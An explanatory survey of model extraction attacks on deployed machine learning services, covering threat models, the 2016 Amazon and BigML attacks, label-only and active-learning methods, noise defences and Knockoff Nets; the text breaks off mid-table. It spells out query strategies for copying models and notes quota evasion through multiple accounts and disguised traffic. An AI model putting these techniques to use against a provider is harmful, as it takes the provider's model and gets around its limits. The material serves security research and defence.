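# Model extraction by users of deployed machine learning systems and the threat models used to analyse it

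## What model extraction is, and what it means for a user to follow the rules

Model extraction means using a machine learning model's own interface to copy its behaviour or recover its parameters, the numbers set by training. The person doing it sends inputs, collects the outputs and builds a second model from them. Many researchers call this model stealing. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) distinguishes it from direct theft, in which someone copies the stored model off a server, whereas an extractor needs only to submit valid inputs and observe the outputs.

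How serious the threat is and which defence would help depend heavily on assumptions about the user. Some researchers assume that the user sends only the inputs the service invites and studies the replies, while others assume that the user tampers with the exchange itself. These assumptions lead to different attacks, and a defence against one may do nothing against the other.

### From queries to a copy

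A deployed model is a trained model in use, such as a spam filter at a mail company, a language model behind a chat window, or an image classifier on a phone. Users often reach it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another, and many providers charge for each request, or query. The target model is the deployed model that a user is copying, and the copy is the model the user builds from the target's answers. Papers also call the copy a surrogate, substitute or student.

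The form of the answer matters a great deal. Suppose the target is a spam filter. For each message it computes one raw number per possible answer, say 2 for "spam" and 0 for "not spam". These raw numbers are logits. A function called the softmax then turns them into confidence scores, which are probabilities that add up to 1. For logits z₁, z₂ and so on, the score for answer i is

exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …).

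In the example, this gives a confidence in "spam" of exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)), or about 88 per cent. The service may return the logits, the scores, or just the word "spam". An interface that returns only the chosen answer, without numbers, gives label-only access. A language model works the same way on a larger scale, computing a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

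In most extraction, the user trains a copy on the target's answers. The user gathers inputs x₁ to xₘ, obtains the target's answers y₁ to yₘ, and adjusts the copy's parameters to minimise the sum of the errors L(C(xᵢ), yᵢ), where C(xᵢ) is the copy's answer to an input and L measures how far that answer is from the target's. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), a survey of attacks on machine learning, gives essentially this formula as the general form of the attack. Labelling data is usually expensive, so the user gains by having the target do it.

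Training one model on the outputs of another is also called distillation. It is a routine way to make a small model from a large one, and the term applies whether or not the large model's owner agreed. With language models, the most useful outputs are often reasoning traces, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a copy trained on these traces can learn how to break a problem into steps as well as what to answer.

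A user can solve for the parameters of a simple model without any training. Take a spam filter that looks only at the number of links in a message, x, and computes the logit for "spam" as wx + b, with the logit for "not spam" fixed at 0. The user sends a message with no links and receives a spam score of 0.12, which corresponds to a logit of about −2, so b is about −2. A message with four links scores 0.88, a logit of about 2, so w is about 1, and the user has recovered the whole model with two queries. A model of this kind with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, and *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) showed that d + 1 random queries are enough to find them with high probability. Under label-only access, the same two messages would have shown only that the label changes somewhere between zero links and four.

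### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

What counts as a good copy depends on what the user wants it for. Suppose the target filter classifies eight out of ten messages correctly, and one user builds a copy that classifies all ten correctly. The copy's task accuracy, the share of inputs on which it gives the right answer, is 100 per cent. Its fidelity, the share on which it gives the same answer as the target, is only 80 per cent, because it doesn't reproduce the target's two mistakes. Another user's copy gives the same answers as the target on all ten messages, so its fidelity is 100 per cent and its task accuracy is 80 per cent. This second copy may still differ from the target on other messages. A copy that gives the same answer as the target on every possible input is functionally equivalent to it.

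These definitions come from *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), which also ties them to motives. It distinguishes theft, where the user wants the model's economic value, from reconnaissance, where the user studies the target before attacking it in some other way. A companion essay, *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020), argues that a thief, who wants to stop paying for the API, should prefer the accurate copy and has no use for the target's mistakes. Someone on reconnaissance should prefer the faithful one. For example, a spammer looking for messages that slip past a filter can test them privately on a copy, but the tests only help if the copy is wrong where the target is wrong. The same holds for membership inference, which tries to establish whether a particular record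 was in the training data.

*SoK* (2025), a review of watermarks for language models, lists uses for stolen models that include reselling them or competing with the provider, avoiding service fees, and searching for weaknesses to exploit. The first two fit the description of theft, and the third is reconnaissance.

Accuracy and fidelity differ only on inputs the target gets wrong, so they are nearly equal when the target is very accurate. In one of Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, the target read house numbers from photographs with 97.36 per cent accuracy. A copy made with 4,000 queries reached 97.07 per cent accuracy and 97.61 per cent fidelity.

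High fidelity is nonetheless hard to reach by training. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on small pictures of clothing, giving the extractor the exact details of the target's training set-up. The copy agreed with the target on 93.4 per cent of ordinary test pictures. Two training runs on the same data produce different models because of random starting values, the random order of the examples, and small irregularities in how graphics chips do arithmetic. Fixing the starting values and the order raised agreement only to 93.7 per cent. Fidelity also depends on which inputs one checks. Agreement fell to 67.1 per cent on pictures that the researchers had altered to provoke mistakes, and to 60.2 per cent on random noise. Spammers and fraudsters care more about inputs like the altered pictures, so a fidelity figure measured on ordinary ones can overstate how well the copy matches the target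 for their purposes.

Functional equivalence is the most a user can achieve from queries alone. Recovering the exact parameters is impossible for many networks, because different parameters can produce identical behaviour. In a common type of network, one can double all the weights leading into a neuron and halve those leading out of it without changing the output for any query. Even functional equivalence can be out of reach in the worst case. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks that give a non-zero output only on a tiny region of their inputs, so a user must search for that region blindly. Where each input can take p values, the search takes on the order of pᵏ queries, with k growing in proportion to the network's width. For 8-bit pixels, p is 256, and a k of only 10 means about 10²⁴ queries. These networks were built to be difficult, so the result does not show how hard it is to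 extract ordinary trained networks.

### What goes into a threat model

A threat model is a description of what an adversary wants, what it knows, what it can do and what resources it can use. The three goals above cover what the adversary wants.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by how much the adversary knows about the system. In a white-box attack the adversary has full knowledge, in a black-box attack little or none, and grey-box attacks cover the range in between. For example, an extractor who does not know the parameters may still know the architecture or have data similar to the training data. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they rely on interfaces that are already open for normal use.

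Capability covers what the user can send and what the model returns. Jagielski and colleagues list five increasingly detailed levels of output: the label alone, the label with its score, the scores of the top few answers, the scores of all answers, and the raw logits. On the input side, some language model services let the user write the opening words of the model's reply, a feature called prefill, while others have removed it.

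The last part is the query budget, the number of queries a user can afford or is allowed. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes this limit to rate limits and cost. Libon and colleagues argue that one number is too crude for language models, and they add a data budget, the number of distinct prompts the user has, because good prompts are hard to write while repeating a query only takes money. For example, a user with 5,000 prompts and 10,000 queries can send each prompt twice and keep the better answer. Libon and colleagues treat whatever the user does on their own computers as free.

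Assumptions about what a user does with a model's replies can change how well a defence appears to work. Libon and colleagues re-examined antidistillation sampling, a technique that alters a language model's word choices to make its text worse training material. Its inventors had tested it against a user who asks each of 5,231 mathematics questions once and trains on the raw replies. Libon and colleagues kept the same questions and number of queries, but deleted the repetitive passages that the defence tends to leave. That alone raised the copy's accuracy well above the figure first reported. The original test was fair for a user who never looks at the data, but that is a strange assumption to make.

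A query budget also depends on how the user behaves. Libon and colleagues note that quotas and monitoring limit the number of queries only to the extent that the user cannot get around them. A threat model that allows a user 10,000 queries a day therefore includes an assumption, usually unstated, about whether the user respects the limit.

### The honest-but-curious and the malicious party

Cryptographers study protocols, which are prescribed sequences of messages between parties who do not fully trust one another. Before they can call a protocol secure, they have to specify how badly a party may behave. An honest-but-curious party, also called semi-honest, follows the protocol but tries to learn more than intended from the information it receives. A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way that helps it, for example by sending malformed messages or stopping halfway.

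A user who chooses inputs to be as revealing as possible still follows the protocol, provided the system accepts each one. Such a user is honest-but-curious, like a card player who counts cards, rather than malicious, which would mean breaking the rules, as a player does by hiding an ace up his sleeve.

Labels such as "curious" and "malicious" describe a role in a particular protocol, and different fields apply them to different parties. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of language models offered as services, observes that researchers working on encrypted inference assume a curious provider. Researchers who study model stealing instead assume a malicious user and treat the provider as the victim.

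*Confidential Machine Learning on Untrusted Platforms* (Sharma and Chen, 2020) surveys methods for training a model in the cloud on data that the cloud must not read. Most of these methods assume that the cloud provider is honest-but-curious, meaning that it performs its share of the computation correctly but may inspect any data that passes through its machines. Many also assume that two providers who split the work do not collude. Most assume that the people who will use the finished model are trustworthy. This is a reasonable simplification when the goal is to protect the data owner from the cloud, but a security proof for such a scheme does not cover extraction by the model's users, because it does not include them as adversaries.

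*VeriML* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2019) reverses the roles. It describes a system for buying a trained model from a server that might cheat. The client uploads data, the server trains the model, and the client checks cryptographic proofs for randomly chosen training steps before paying and receiving the result. The server is "malicious but rational", meaning that it departs from the protocol only when doing so earns it money, for instance by skipping part of the training. The client is honest-but-curious and may try to learn the model before paying for it.

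VeriML assumes a client who is curious about the model, but its protection against that curiosity covers only what leaks from the proofs and messages before payment. The paper explicitly places model extraction from prediction results outside its scope. Its client assumption is therefore not evidence that honest-but-curious users pose little extraction risk, or that the system withstands them.

*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) defines the extractor as a "dishonest user who interacts with the server only via the query interface". A cryptographer would call this user honest-but-curious, because they send valid queries and analyse the answers. "Dishonest" here describes the user's purpose, and model stealing research uses "malicious user" in much the same way.

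*SEEK* (2022) describes an extraction attack on encrypted inference in which a client interferes with the protocol so that the target's answers form a system of linear equations, then solves it for the model's parameters. According to the paper, a protocol with security against malicious parties mitigates the attack. Such a protocol forces the client to follow its rules but still delivers correct answers, as it should, so it does not stop a client from training a copy of the model on those answers.

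### Protocol rules and terms of use

Two sets of rules apply to a paying customer, and they are often confused because both are called "rules". Protocol rules define what the system technically lets a user send and do, including the format of a query, the order of messages, and the number of requests per minute. Terms of use define what the provider's contract permits, whether or not the system enforces it. Similarly, counting cards breaks no rule of blackjack, but a casino may still refuse to deal to anyone who does it.

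Some providers' contracts ban training other models on the outputs. This ban is a term of use, and no format check can enforce it, because a query looks the same whether its author reads the answer or adds it to a training set. A system may also have protocol rules that no contract mentions. For example, a research group might run an encrypted-inference service for volunteers with no written conditions. A volunteer who altered the encrypted messages would then violate only the protocol.

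| | Within the terms of use | Against the terms of use |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps the protocol rules** | A customer whose contract allows training on outputs sends ordinary queries and trains a copy on the answers | A customer sends the same queries and trains the same copy, although the contract forbids it |
| **Breaks the protocol rules** | A volunteer alters the messages of an encrypted service to expose its parameters, and no term forbids this | A customer whose contract forbids training on outputs disguises their traffic to get past the provider's limits, then trains a copy |

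A user who reaches a quota and continues under a second name is harder to classify, because the queries are all well formed and the system accepts them. It still makes sense to count this as breaking the protocol rules, because the quota exists to stop that user from sending those queries and the second name is used to get around it. Disguised traffic belongs in the same category. Libon and colleagues cite an allegation by OpenAI that the Chinese developer DeepSeek routed queries through obfuscated third-party routers to avoid detection. If that is true, and if the contract barred the training, the conduct falls in the bottom right-hand cell.

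These labels describe what a user does and leave open whether the user means harm, which the provider usually cannot determine either. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) models a server that must answer without knowing whether the user is benign, and Wang and Luan also say that defenders typically cannot tell a benign query from an adversarial one. The volunteer who alters encrypted messages may be a security researcher who intends to report the flaw. A fraudster, meanwhile, can send a bank's screening model a few hundred valid transactions, build a copy from the responses, and use it to work out which payments will get through. He would violate no protocol rule and perhaps no term he had agreed to.

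## Prediction services that return confidence scores: the 2016 attacks on Amazon and BigML

An early version of the extraction problem came from spam filtering. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, imagined a spammer who can submit any message to a filter and learns only whether the filter blocks it. The spammer wants to find the message that gets through while weakening his sales pitch as little as possible, rather than to copy the whole filter.

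A linear filter adds up weighted features and blocks a message when the total passes a threshold, so the spammer finds that message by estimating the weights. He takes one blocked message and one accepted message, and changes the features of the first to match the second, one at a time, until the label flips. The last feature he changed must have a nonzero weight. He adjusts it until the message sits almost on the boundary, moves it one unit away, then measures how far he must change each other feature to flip the label again. A feature that needs only half a unit has twice the weight of the first. This requires features that vary continuously. With yes-or-no features, such as the presence of a word, the weights are much harder to find, but the spammer can still find a message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. Lowd and Meek tried this on filters they had trained on 500,000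 Hotmail messages, and judged the number of queries reasonable.

In their 2016 paper, *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Florian Tramèr and four colleagues moved the problem from spam filters to businesses that sell predictions. They studied cloud services run by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML. A customer uploads a data set, the service trains a model on it, and the customer then sends queries. Google and BigML also let customers sell access to their models. Google charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries, and Amazon charged $0.10. All four services returned detailed confidence scores and accepted incomplete queries, in which the user leaves some features blank.

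A copied model could hurt both a model owner who charges other users per prediction and the prediction service itself. Amazon and Google did not let customers download their trained models, so the companies could recover the cost of training through later prediction fees. But a customer could have the service train a model on a very large data set, extract it with a few queries, and then make predictions without paying the service.

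Tramèr and colleagues assumed a user who knows neither the model's parameters nor its training data, and who sends only queries that the service accepts. They kept to this in their own tests and made no attempt to get around authentication or access controls. They used the services' real interfaces but attacked only models in their own accounts, which stood in for a victim's models.

### Solving for the weights

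The simplest target is logistic regression, a model that computes one logit from a weighted sum of the input's features. With d features x = (x₁, …, x_d), weights w and offset b, the confidence score is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b))), where w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d.

Rearranging gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b.

The service returns p, so each query gives one linear equation in the weights and the offset. As with the one-feature spam filter earlier, d + 1 queries are enough to solve for them if none is redundant. With two features, for example, the queries (0,0), (1,0) and (2,0) are not enough because they never vary the second feature.

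Suppose the hidden model has w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5, and the user sends (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1).

| Query | Score returned | Logit | Score rounded to two decimals | Logit from the rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| (1,0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 2.44 |
| (0,1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | 0.38 | −0.49 |

The first query gives b = 0.5 directly. Subtracting it from the second logit gives w₁ = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2, and subtracting it from the third gives w₂ = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. The user could have chosen all three queries in advance and sent them in one batch.

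On real data sets, Tramèr and colleagues extracted two-class logistic regressions with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the target on every test input, and their scores differed from the target's by less than one part in a billion. At Google's minimum price, each attack would have cost less than ten cents.

The method also works on models that choose among more than two classes. Each query then returns one score per class, which gives the user several equations. These equations are no longer linear, but the user can solve them numerically by adjusting a copy until its scores match the ones returned. A model with 530 unknown parameters took 530 queries to copy perfectly. A small neural network with 2,225 parameters was harder to copy, because the numerical search can stop at a solution that fits the returned scores well but differs from the target. With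 2,225 queries the copy agreed with the target on 98.68 per cent of test inputs, and with 11,125 queries it agreed on 99.96 per cent. Recovering the exact weights of deeper networks requires other methods.

A copy can also expose the people in the training data. An earlier attack, model inversion, reconstructs a face by searching for the image that a face-recognition model most confidently assigns to a given person. Through an API, that search takes about 20,600 queries per face, or about 800,000 for the 40 people in the data set that Tramèr and colleagues used. They instead used 41,216 queries to build an approximate copy, then ran the search on the copy at no further charge. The reconstructed faces looked the same as those from the original model.

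Amazon's service posed an extra obstacle because, by default, it transformed each input before passing it to the model. It sorted every numeric feature into bins that held equal numbers of training records, and the model had a separate weight for each bin. To find the edges of the bins, the researchers varied one feature at a time and noted where the answer changed. Incomplete queries then made the weights easy to recover. When a user left a feature blank, Amazon set all of that feature's bins to zero, so a query with only one feature filled in isolated a single unknown weight.

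### What rounding hides

A provider might respond by returning less precise scores. In the worked example, the user calculates w = (1.95, −0.98) and b = 0.49 from the rounded scores. All three parameters are wrong by a few per cent, so rounding hides the exact model.

Rounding barely changes the labels the copy predicts, so the copy still serves a user who wants free predictions. The target's label changes at the line x₂ = 2x₁ + 0.5, and the copy's changes at x₂ = 1.994x₁ + 0.5. If both features range from −1 to 1, the two models disagree on about one point in 2,300. The difference is small because the label depends only on the ratios of the three parameters, and rounding shrank all three by similar proportions.

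Rounding causes larger errors in the logit when the score p is close to 0 or 1, because a small error in p is multiplied by about 1 / (p(1 − p)). Rounding to two decimals shifts a score by up to 0.005, which moves the logit by about 0.02 when p is 0.5, but by about 0.5 when p is 0.99. A score that rounds to 1.00 gives no usable equation. The user can reduce the effect of rounding by choosing inputs with scores near 0.5, or by sending more queries than there are unknowns and finding the solution that fits best.

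Tramèr and colleagues attacked multiclass models whose confidence scores were rounded to between two and five decimal places. Rounding to four or five places had no effect on the attack, and BigML already rounded to five. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than attacks that used labels alone.

### Following the paths of a decision tree

Equation solving fails on decision trees. A tree applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether an applicant's income exceeds $40,000, and ends at a leaf that holds the answer. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same label and score, so a small change in income usually leaves both unchanged, and an attacker can't solve for weights from the score.

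The score still helps identify which leaf an input reached, because two inputs with different scores must have reached different leaves. Suppose a tree for loan applications returns "approve, 0.83127" for a tenant who earns $50,000. The user resubmits the application with an income of zero and then of $100,000, and gets a different score each time. A binary search, which halves the interval with each query, then shows that the tree returns 0.83127 for incomes between $40,000 and $60,000. Locating one of these thresholds to the nearest dollar takes about 17 queries. Next the user changes "tenant" to "owner" to see whether housing matters on this path. Every new score reveals an unexplored leaf, and the user repeats the procedure there until no new leaves appear. Tramèr and colleagues called this path finding.

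With this method, the user can miss the question that separates two leaves if both have the same label and score. One BigML tree, which predicted how people like their steak, had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of label and score. The copy extracted by basic path finding agreed with this tree on 92.45 per cent of the test data.

Incomplete queries solved this problem too. BigML's trees stored an answer at every question as well as at every leaf, and returned it when the input lacked the feature needed for that question. A user could send an empty query to get the answer stored at the top of the tree, then fill in one feature at a time. Only the feature used in the first question changed the answer, so the user could learn that question and then work down the tree layer by layer. This version of the attack copied the steak tree perfectly. For a 318-leaf tree trained on tax records,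 it cut the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609.

The paper's summary lists four attacks on the live services, shown in the table. Two more attacks, on other Amazon models, took 278 and 644 queries. In every case, the copy matched the target on all the inputs tested.

| Service | Model type | Data set | Queries | Time (seconds) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 | $0.07 |
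| Amazon | Logistic regression | Income in census records | 1,485 | 149 | $0.15 |
| BigML | Decision tree | Credit risk | 1,150 | 631 | Depends on the owner's fee |
| BigML | Decision tree | Steak preferences | 4,013 | 2,088 | Depends on the owner's fee |

Most of the attack time was spent waiting for replies, which each took about a tenth of a second at Amazon and half a second at BigML. Copying the credit tree would save money for anyone who expected to need more than 1,150 predictions.

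Rounding confidence scores protects trees better than it protects linear models, because it gives more leaves the same score. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on most of the classification trees. It did not protect regression trees, which predict a number such as a price, because the prediction itself identifies the leaf.

*BarkBeetle* (2025) still describes platforms like BigML as accepting incomplete queries. For *TrEEStealer* (2026), researchers trained newer trees with BigML's default settings and found that returning confidence scores can still make extraction considerably more accurate and efficient. They also found that the API's answers alone were not enough to copy larger regression trees well. Doing so required a side channel, meaning information that leaks from the hardware while the model runs. By comparison, the two regression trees that Tramèr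 and colleagues copied perfectly had only 49 and 155 leaves.

### Withholding the scores

The obvious defence is to return only labels. The user is then in the same position as the spammer, and Lowd and Meek's method still works on two-class linear models. Tramèr and colleagues also tried a more general approach, adaptive retraining. The user labels some random inputs through the API, trains a copy on them, and finds new inputs that the copy classifies with the least confidence. These inputs lie near the copy's decision boundary, where a label is most informative. The user sends them to the API and trains the copy again.

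| Target | Average queries with scores | Average queries with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 41 | 827 for over 99% agreement; about 2,050 with Lowd and Meek's method |
| Multiclass logistic regression | 260 | 26,000 for over 99.9% agreement |
| Small neural network | 5,410 for over 99.9% agreement | 108,200 for about 99% agreement |

Withholding scores thus multiplied the number of queries by between 20 and 100. Whether that protects a model depends on the price per query. At Amazon's rate, 26,000 queries cost $2.60 and 108,200 cost about $11, which would not deter anyone with a commercial motive. At ten cents per prediction, withholding scores would raise the cost of the multiclass attack from $26 to $2,600, and a customer with modest needs would do better to keep paying for predictions. Honest customers also lose the scores, which some of them need.

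The same trade-off applies when a provider returns more than a score. Some services explain their answers, for example with a counterfactual, which is a similar input that would have received a different label. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) reports that an attack using counterfactuals recovers the exact decision tree in many settings with orders of magnitude fewer queries than path finding. For a linear model, a single explanation that reports how the output responds to each feature reveals all the weights.

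### Active learning and randomised answers

Adaptive retraining borrows from active learning, a branch of machine learning for when labels are hard to obtain. An active learning algorithm selects the examples expected to be most informative and requests labels only for those. For example, if a model outputs "no" below some threshold between 0 and 1 and "yes" above it, finding the threshold to within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 labels with random examples, but only about ten with binary search.

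Chandrasekaran and colleagues formalised this resemblance. In their definition, a user who knows the type of model may send at most q queries and must then produce a copy. The user has an ε-extraction attack with confidence γ if the copy's error is at most ε with probability at least γ, whichever model of that type the server holds. Any active learner that may invent its own inputs and reaches error ε with probability 1 − δ after q queries is therefore an ε-extraction attack with q queries and confidence 1 − δ. The user simply runs the learner and has the prediction service supply the labels.

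Any advance in this kind of active learning is therefore also a new attack on prediction services. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used one such algorithm to extract a linear model with 64 features from labels alone, with 900 queries that would cost $0.09 at Amazon's rate. On a breast cancer data set, the algorithm needed 400 queries, compared with 970 for Lowd and Meek's method. Their decision tree results are weaker evidence of copying, because they report accuracy on the task rather than agreement with the target. On the steak data, the copy scored 73.1 per cent and the target 52.1 per cent. If both figures come from the same test set, the two models disagree on at least a fifth of it.

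The link also shows what happens when a provider deliberately gives some wrong answers. Suppose the server flips each label with a fixed probability ρ below one half. The user can send every query several times and take the majority answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that an attack which needs q queries without noise then needs at most

(8 / (1 − 2ρ)²) · q · ln(q / δ)

queries, at the cost of doubling the probability of failure from δ to 2δ. With q = 900, ρ = 0.4 and δ = 0.01, this comes to about two million queries, or $205. An algorithm designed for noisy labels did much better and extracted the 64-feature model with 36,546 queries, for $3.65. Meanwhile, a server with ρ = 0.4 gives honest customers the wrong answer four times out of ten. The majority vote does rely on fresh noise for each repeated query, so a server that stored its first answer and repeated it would defeat that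 particular trick.

A better defence concentrates the noise near the decision boundary, where active learners send most of their queries. One scheme draws a slightly different linear model for every query. The models agree on clear cases and disagree near the boundary, so honest customers rarely notice, while an active learner gets answers that are little better than random. Active-learning attacks failed against this scheme, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues then broke it with a cruder method. The user sends random inputs from all directions, multiplies each by its label (+1 or −1), and averages the results. The errors cancel, so the average points in the direction of the weights. An error of about 0.1 took up to 10,000 queries, or $1, but an error of about 0.001 took around ten million, or $1,000.

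*A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* gives a guarantee for a related scheme, in which the server answers at random within a chosen region. Under its assumptions, if honest customers get correct answers a fraction 1 − ε of the time, a user who trains on random queries can expect a copy that agrees with the target at most a fraction 1 − ε of the time. This is weak protection, since a server that is right 98 per cent of the time may still yield a 98 per cent faithful copy. The result also assumes that the model class includes a model that gives the opposite answer to the target throughout the region and the same answer everywhere else. No such model exists for a linear target with an even strip of noise around its boundary, and the user can place the copy's boundary in the middle of the strip.

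### Why the user has little reason to break the rules

In all the attacks on Amazon and BigML, the attacker was what cryptographers call an honest-but-curious user. The attacker sent only valid queries, paid the normal charge for each, and learned from the answers. The figures would be the same whether or not a contract forbade the copying.

It is natural to assume here that the user doesn't cheat, because cheating would gain them very little. The server holds the model and does all the computing, and the user only supplies an input, so there are no intermediate messages to tamper with. A malformed query would at best produce an error, while valid queries already reveal the whole model. Even incomplete queries were a documented feature for customers with missing data. Evading payment would have saved the user 15 cents on the most expensive of the Amazon attacks.

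A provider therefore cannot defend such a service by enforcing its protocol more strictly. It can make the answers less informative or charge more for them, but either change hurts honest customers too. It can also look for suspicious patterns across many queries, since a single query is not enough to identify an extractor.

The assumption becomes less safe as these defences improve. A precise copy of the randomised linear model took around ten million queries. If the provider also capped each account at 10,000 queries a day, a user with one account would need almost three years to make the copy, but could finish in a day by using a thousand accounts.

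## Copying image classifiers with ordinary pictures

A deep image classifier has millions of parameters spread over dozens of layers, so a user can't solve for the weights by rearranging a formula, as with logistic regression. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) tried the approach used against prediction services in 2016 on such classifiers, and their copies did no better than chance.

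Users can still copy these models by training their own network on pictures that the target has labelled. Suitable pictures are hard to find because owners usually keep their training data private. The main experiments date from 2016 to 2023 and used image networks that are now old.

### Altering a handful of examples

An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that a person still recognises it correctly but a model misclassifies it. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) wanted to make such inputs for a classifier that they could only query through an API. They needed to know how the model's output responds to each pixel, which the API didn't reveal but a copy of the model would.

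Their target ran on MetaMind, an online service that trained a classifier on 50,000 handwritten digits they had uploaded. It was 94.97 per cent accurate and returned only labels. The researchers drew 100 digits with a laptop trackpad, had the target label them, and trained a first copy. They then used the copy to work out, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the copy's score for the label that the target had given. Shifting every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that raises the score produced a new picture:

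x′ = x + λ · sign(∂C_y(x) / ∂x).

Here C_y(x) is the copy's score for label y, and λ is the step size, set to 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The researchers sent the new pictures to the target, retrained the copy on the larger set, and repeated the process. Each round doubled the set, so six rounds turned 100 pictures into 6,400. The new pictures are shifted in the directions in which the output changes most, so their labels help to locate the target's decision boundaries. The researchers had earlier used random noise to choose queries, but those copies failed to learn.

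The final copy was only 67 per cent accurate, and another, trained on a set expanded from 150 standard test digits, reached 81.2 per cent. Neither was accurate enough to serve as a free substitute for the target, but the target misclassified 78.72 per cent of the adversarial examples made with the first copy and 84.24 per cent of those made with the second. Task accuracy matters little for this kind of reconnaissance. In a test on traffic signs, adversarial examples made with a copy that was 60 per cent accurate succeeded about as often as those made with copies that were 71 per cent accurate. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a defence against model stealing, also describes copies built for adversarial examples as much less accurate than copies built to do the target's job.

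### Sending photographs of something else

Orekondy and colleagues wanted a copy that could perform the target's task. They assumed a user who doesn't know the target's architecture, its training data, or even what its classes mean. For example, a classifier of 200 bird species would give this user 200 scores per picture without showing which species each score is for.

The user begins by choosing a large pool of photographs. One pool was the 1.2 million images of ImageNet, a public collection sorted into 1,000 categories, and another held 550,000 images from the photo site Flickr. The user draws pictures from the pool at random, sends them to the target, and records the scores. A picture of a kettle goes to the bird classifier like any other. The user then takes a network already trained on ImageNet and trains it further to reproduce the target's scores, by minimising

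L = −(y₁ log ŷ₁ + y₂ log ŷ₂ + …),

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the target's scores and ŷ₁, ŷ₂ and so on are the copy's. Suppose there are two classes and the target returns 0.7 and 0.3. A copy that returns 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and a copy that returns 0.7 and 0.3 has the lowest possible loss, 0.61. The target's doubts therefore teach the copy something as well as its first choice.

Random drawing wastes queries on kettles, so Orekondy and colleagues also tested an adaptive method. It uses the pool's own category names, arranged in a tree from broad to narrow, and gives each category z a preference H(z). At each level of the tree, the probability π(z) of choosing a category comes from applying the softmax to these preferences. After each query the user computes a reward r and updates the preference for the chosen category:

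H(z) ← H(z) + α(r − r̄)(1 − π(z)),

where r̄ is the recent average reward and α shrinks as the category is chosen more often. A category that earns more than the average becomes more likely to come up again.

The researchers tried several rewards, alone and in combination. The certainty reward is the gap between the target's two highest scores. If the bird classifier gives a photograph of a gull 0.90 and 0.05, the reward is 0.85. If it gives a photograph of a kettle 0.12 and 0.10, the reward is 0.02. High certainty suggests that the picture resembles the target's training data. On its own, this reward could lead the user to keep sending gulls, so a diversity reward favours pictures that raise the scores of classes the target has recently predicted less. Another reward is the copy's current loss on the picture, which directs queries to pictures where the copy's predictions still differ from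 the target's. Orekondy and colleagues report that the adaptive method saved queries in some settings and improved the copies.

They also tested the attack on a popular commercial image-analysis API and reported that a "reasonable knockoff" could cost as little as $30.

Atli, Szyller and colleagues repeated the attack independently in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019). They sent each target 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each category, and trained copies on the full scores. The table gives task accuracy in both studies.

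| Target's task | Classes also named in ImageNet | Original study: target and copy | Repetition: target and copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 42% | 78.8%, 75.4% | 74.6%, 72.2% |
| 200 bird species | 1% | 76.5%, 68.0% | 77.2%, 70.9% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 0% | 58.1%, 47.7% | 71.1%, 53.5% |
| 43 traffic signs | 0% | not tested | 98.1%, 94.8% |
| 10 animals and vehicles | 0% | not tested | 94.6%, 88.2% |

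The traffic sign result is the most surprising, because the copy scored within four points of the target even though none of the sign classes appears in ImageNet. The result in the last row is less surprising, since ImageNet contains many dogs and ships under narrower class names. The attack did worst on retinal scans, which look nothing like ordinary photographs.

As in the 2016 attacks, the user is honest-but-curious. Each query is a valid photograph that a customer might upload. The distorted digits that Papernot and colleagues sent were also valid queries, but looked much less like normal traffic.

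### When the copy turns out worse

Atli and colleagues then tested how much the success depended on favourable conditions. In the repetition, the target and the copy had both started from ResNet-34, a 34-layer network already trained on ImageNet. The researchers replaced two of the targets with smaller networks trained from scratch. The new traffic sign target was 91.5 per cent accurate, but its copy reached only 54.5 per cent. For the ten animals and vehicles, the figures were 84.5 and 61.4 per cent.

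Differences in architecture alone don't explain these drops. A copy built from a different pre-trained network, VGG16, still reached 90.1 per cent against the original traffic sign target. Using VGG16 barely helped against the targets trained from scratch. The attack seems to work best when the target's owner also started from a public pre-trained network, as many owners do to save data and computing time.

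The form of the answers also affected the copies' performance. In a separate comparison, Atli and colleagues trained one copy on full scores and another on labels alone. The full-score copies were mostly weaker than those in the repetition, so the figures are best compared within each row.

| Target's task | Copy trained on all scores | Copy trained on labels only |
|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 68.5% | 41.9% |
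| 200 bird species | 54.8% | 18.0% |
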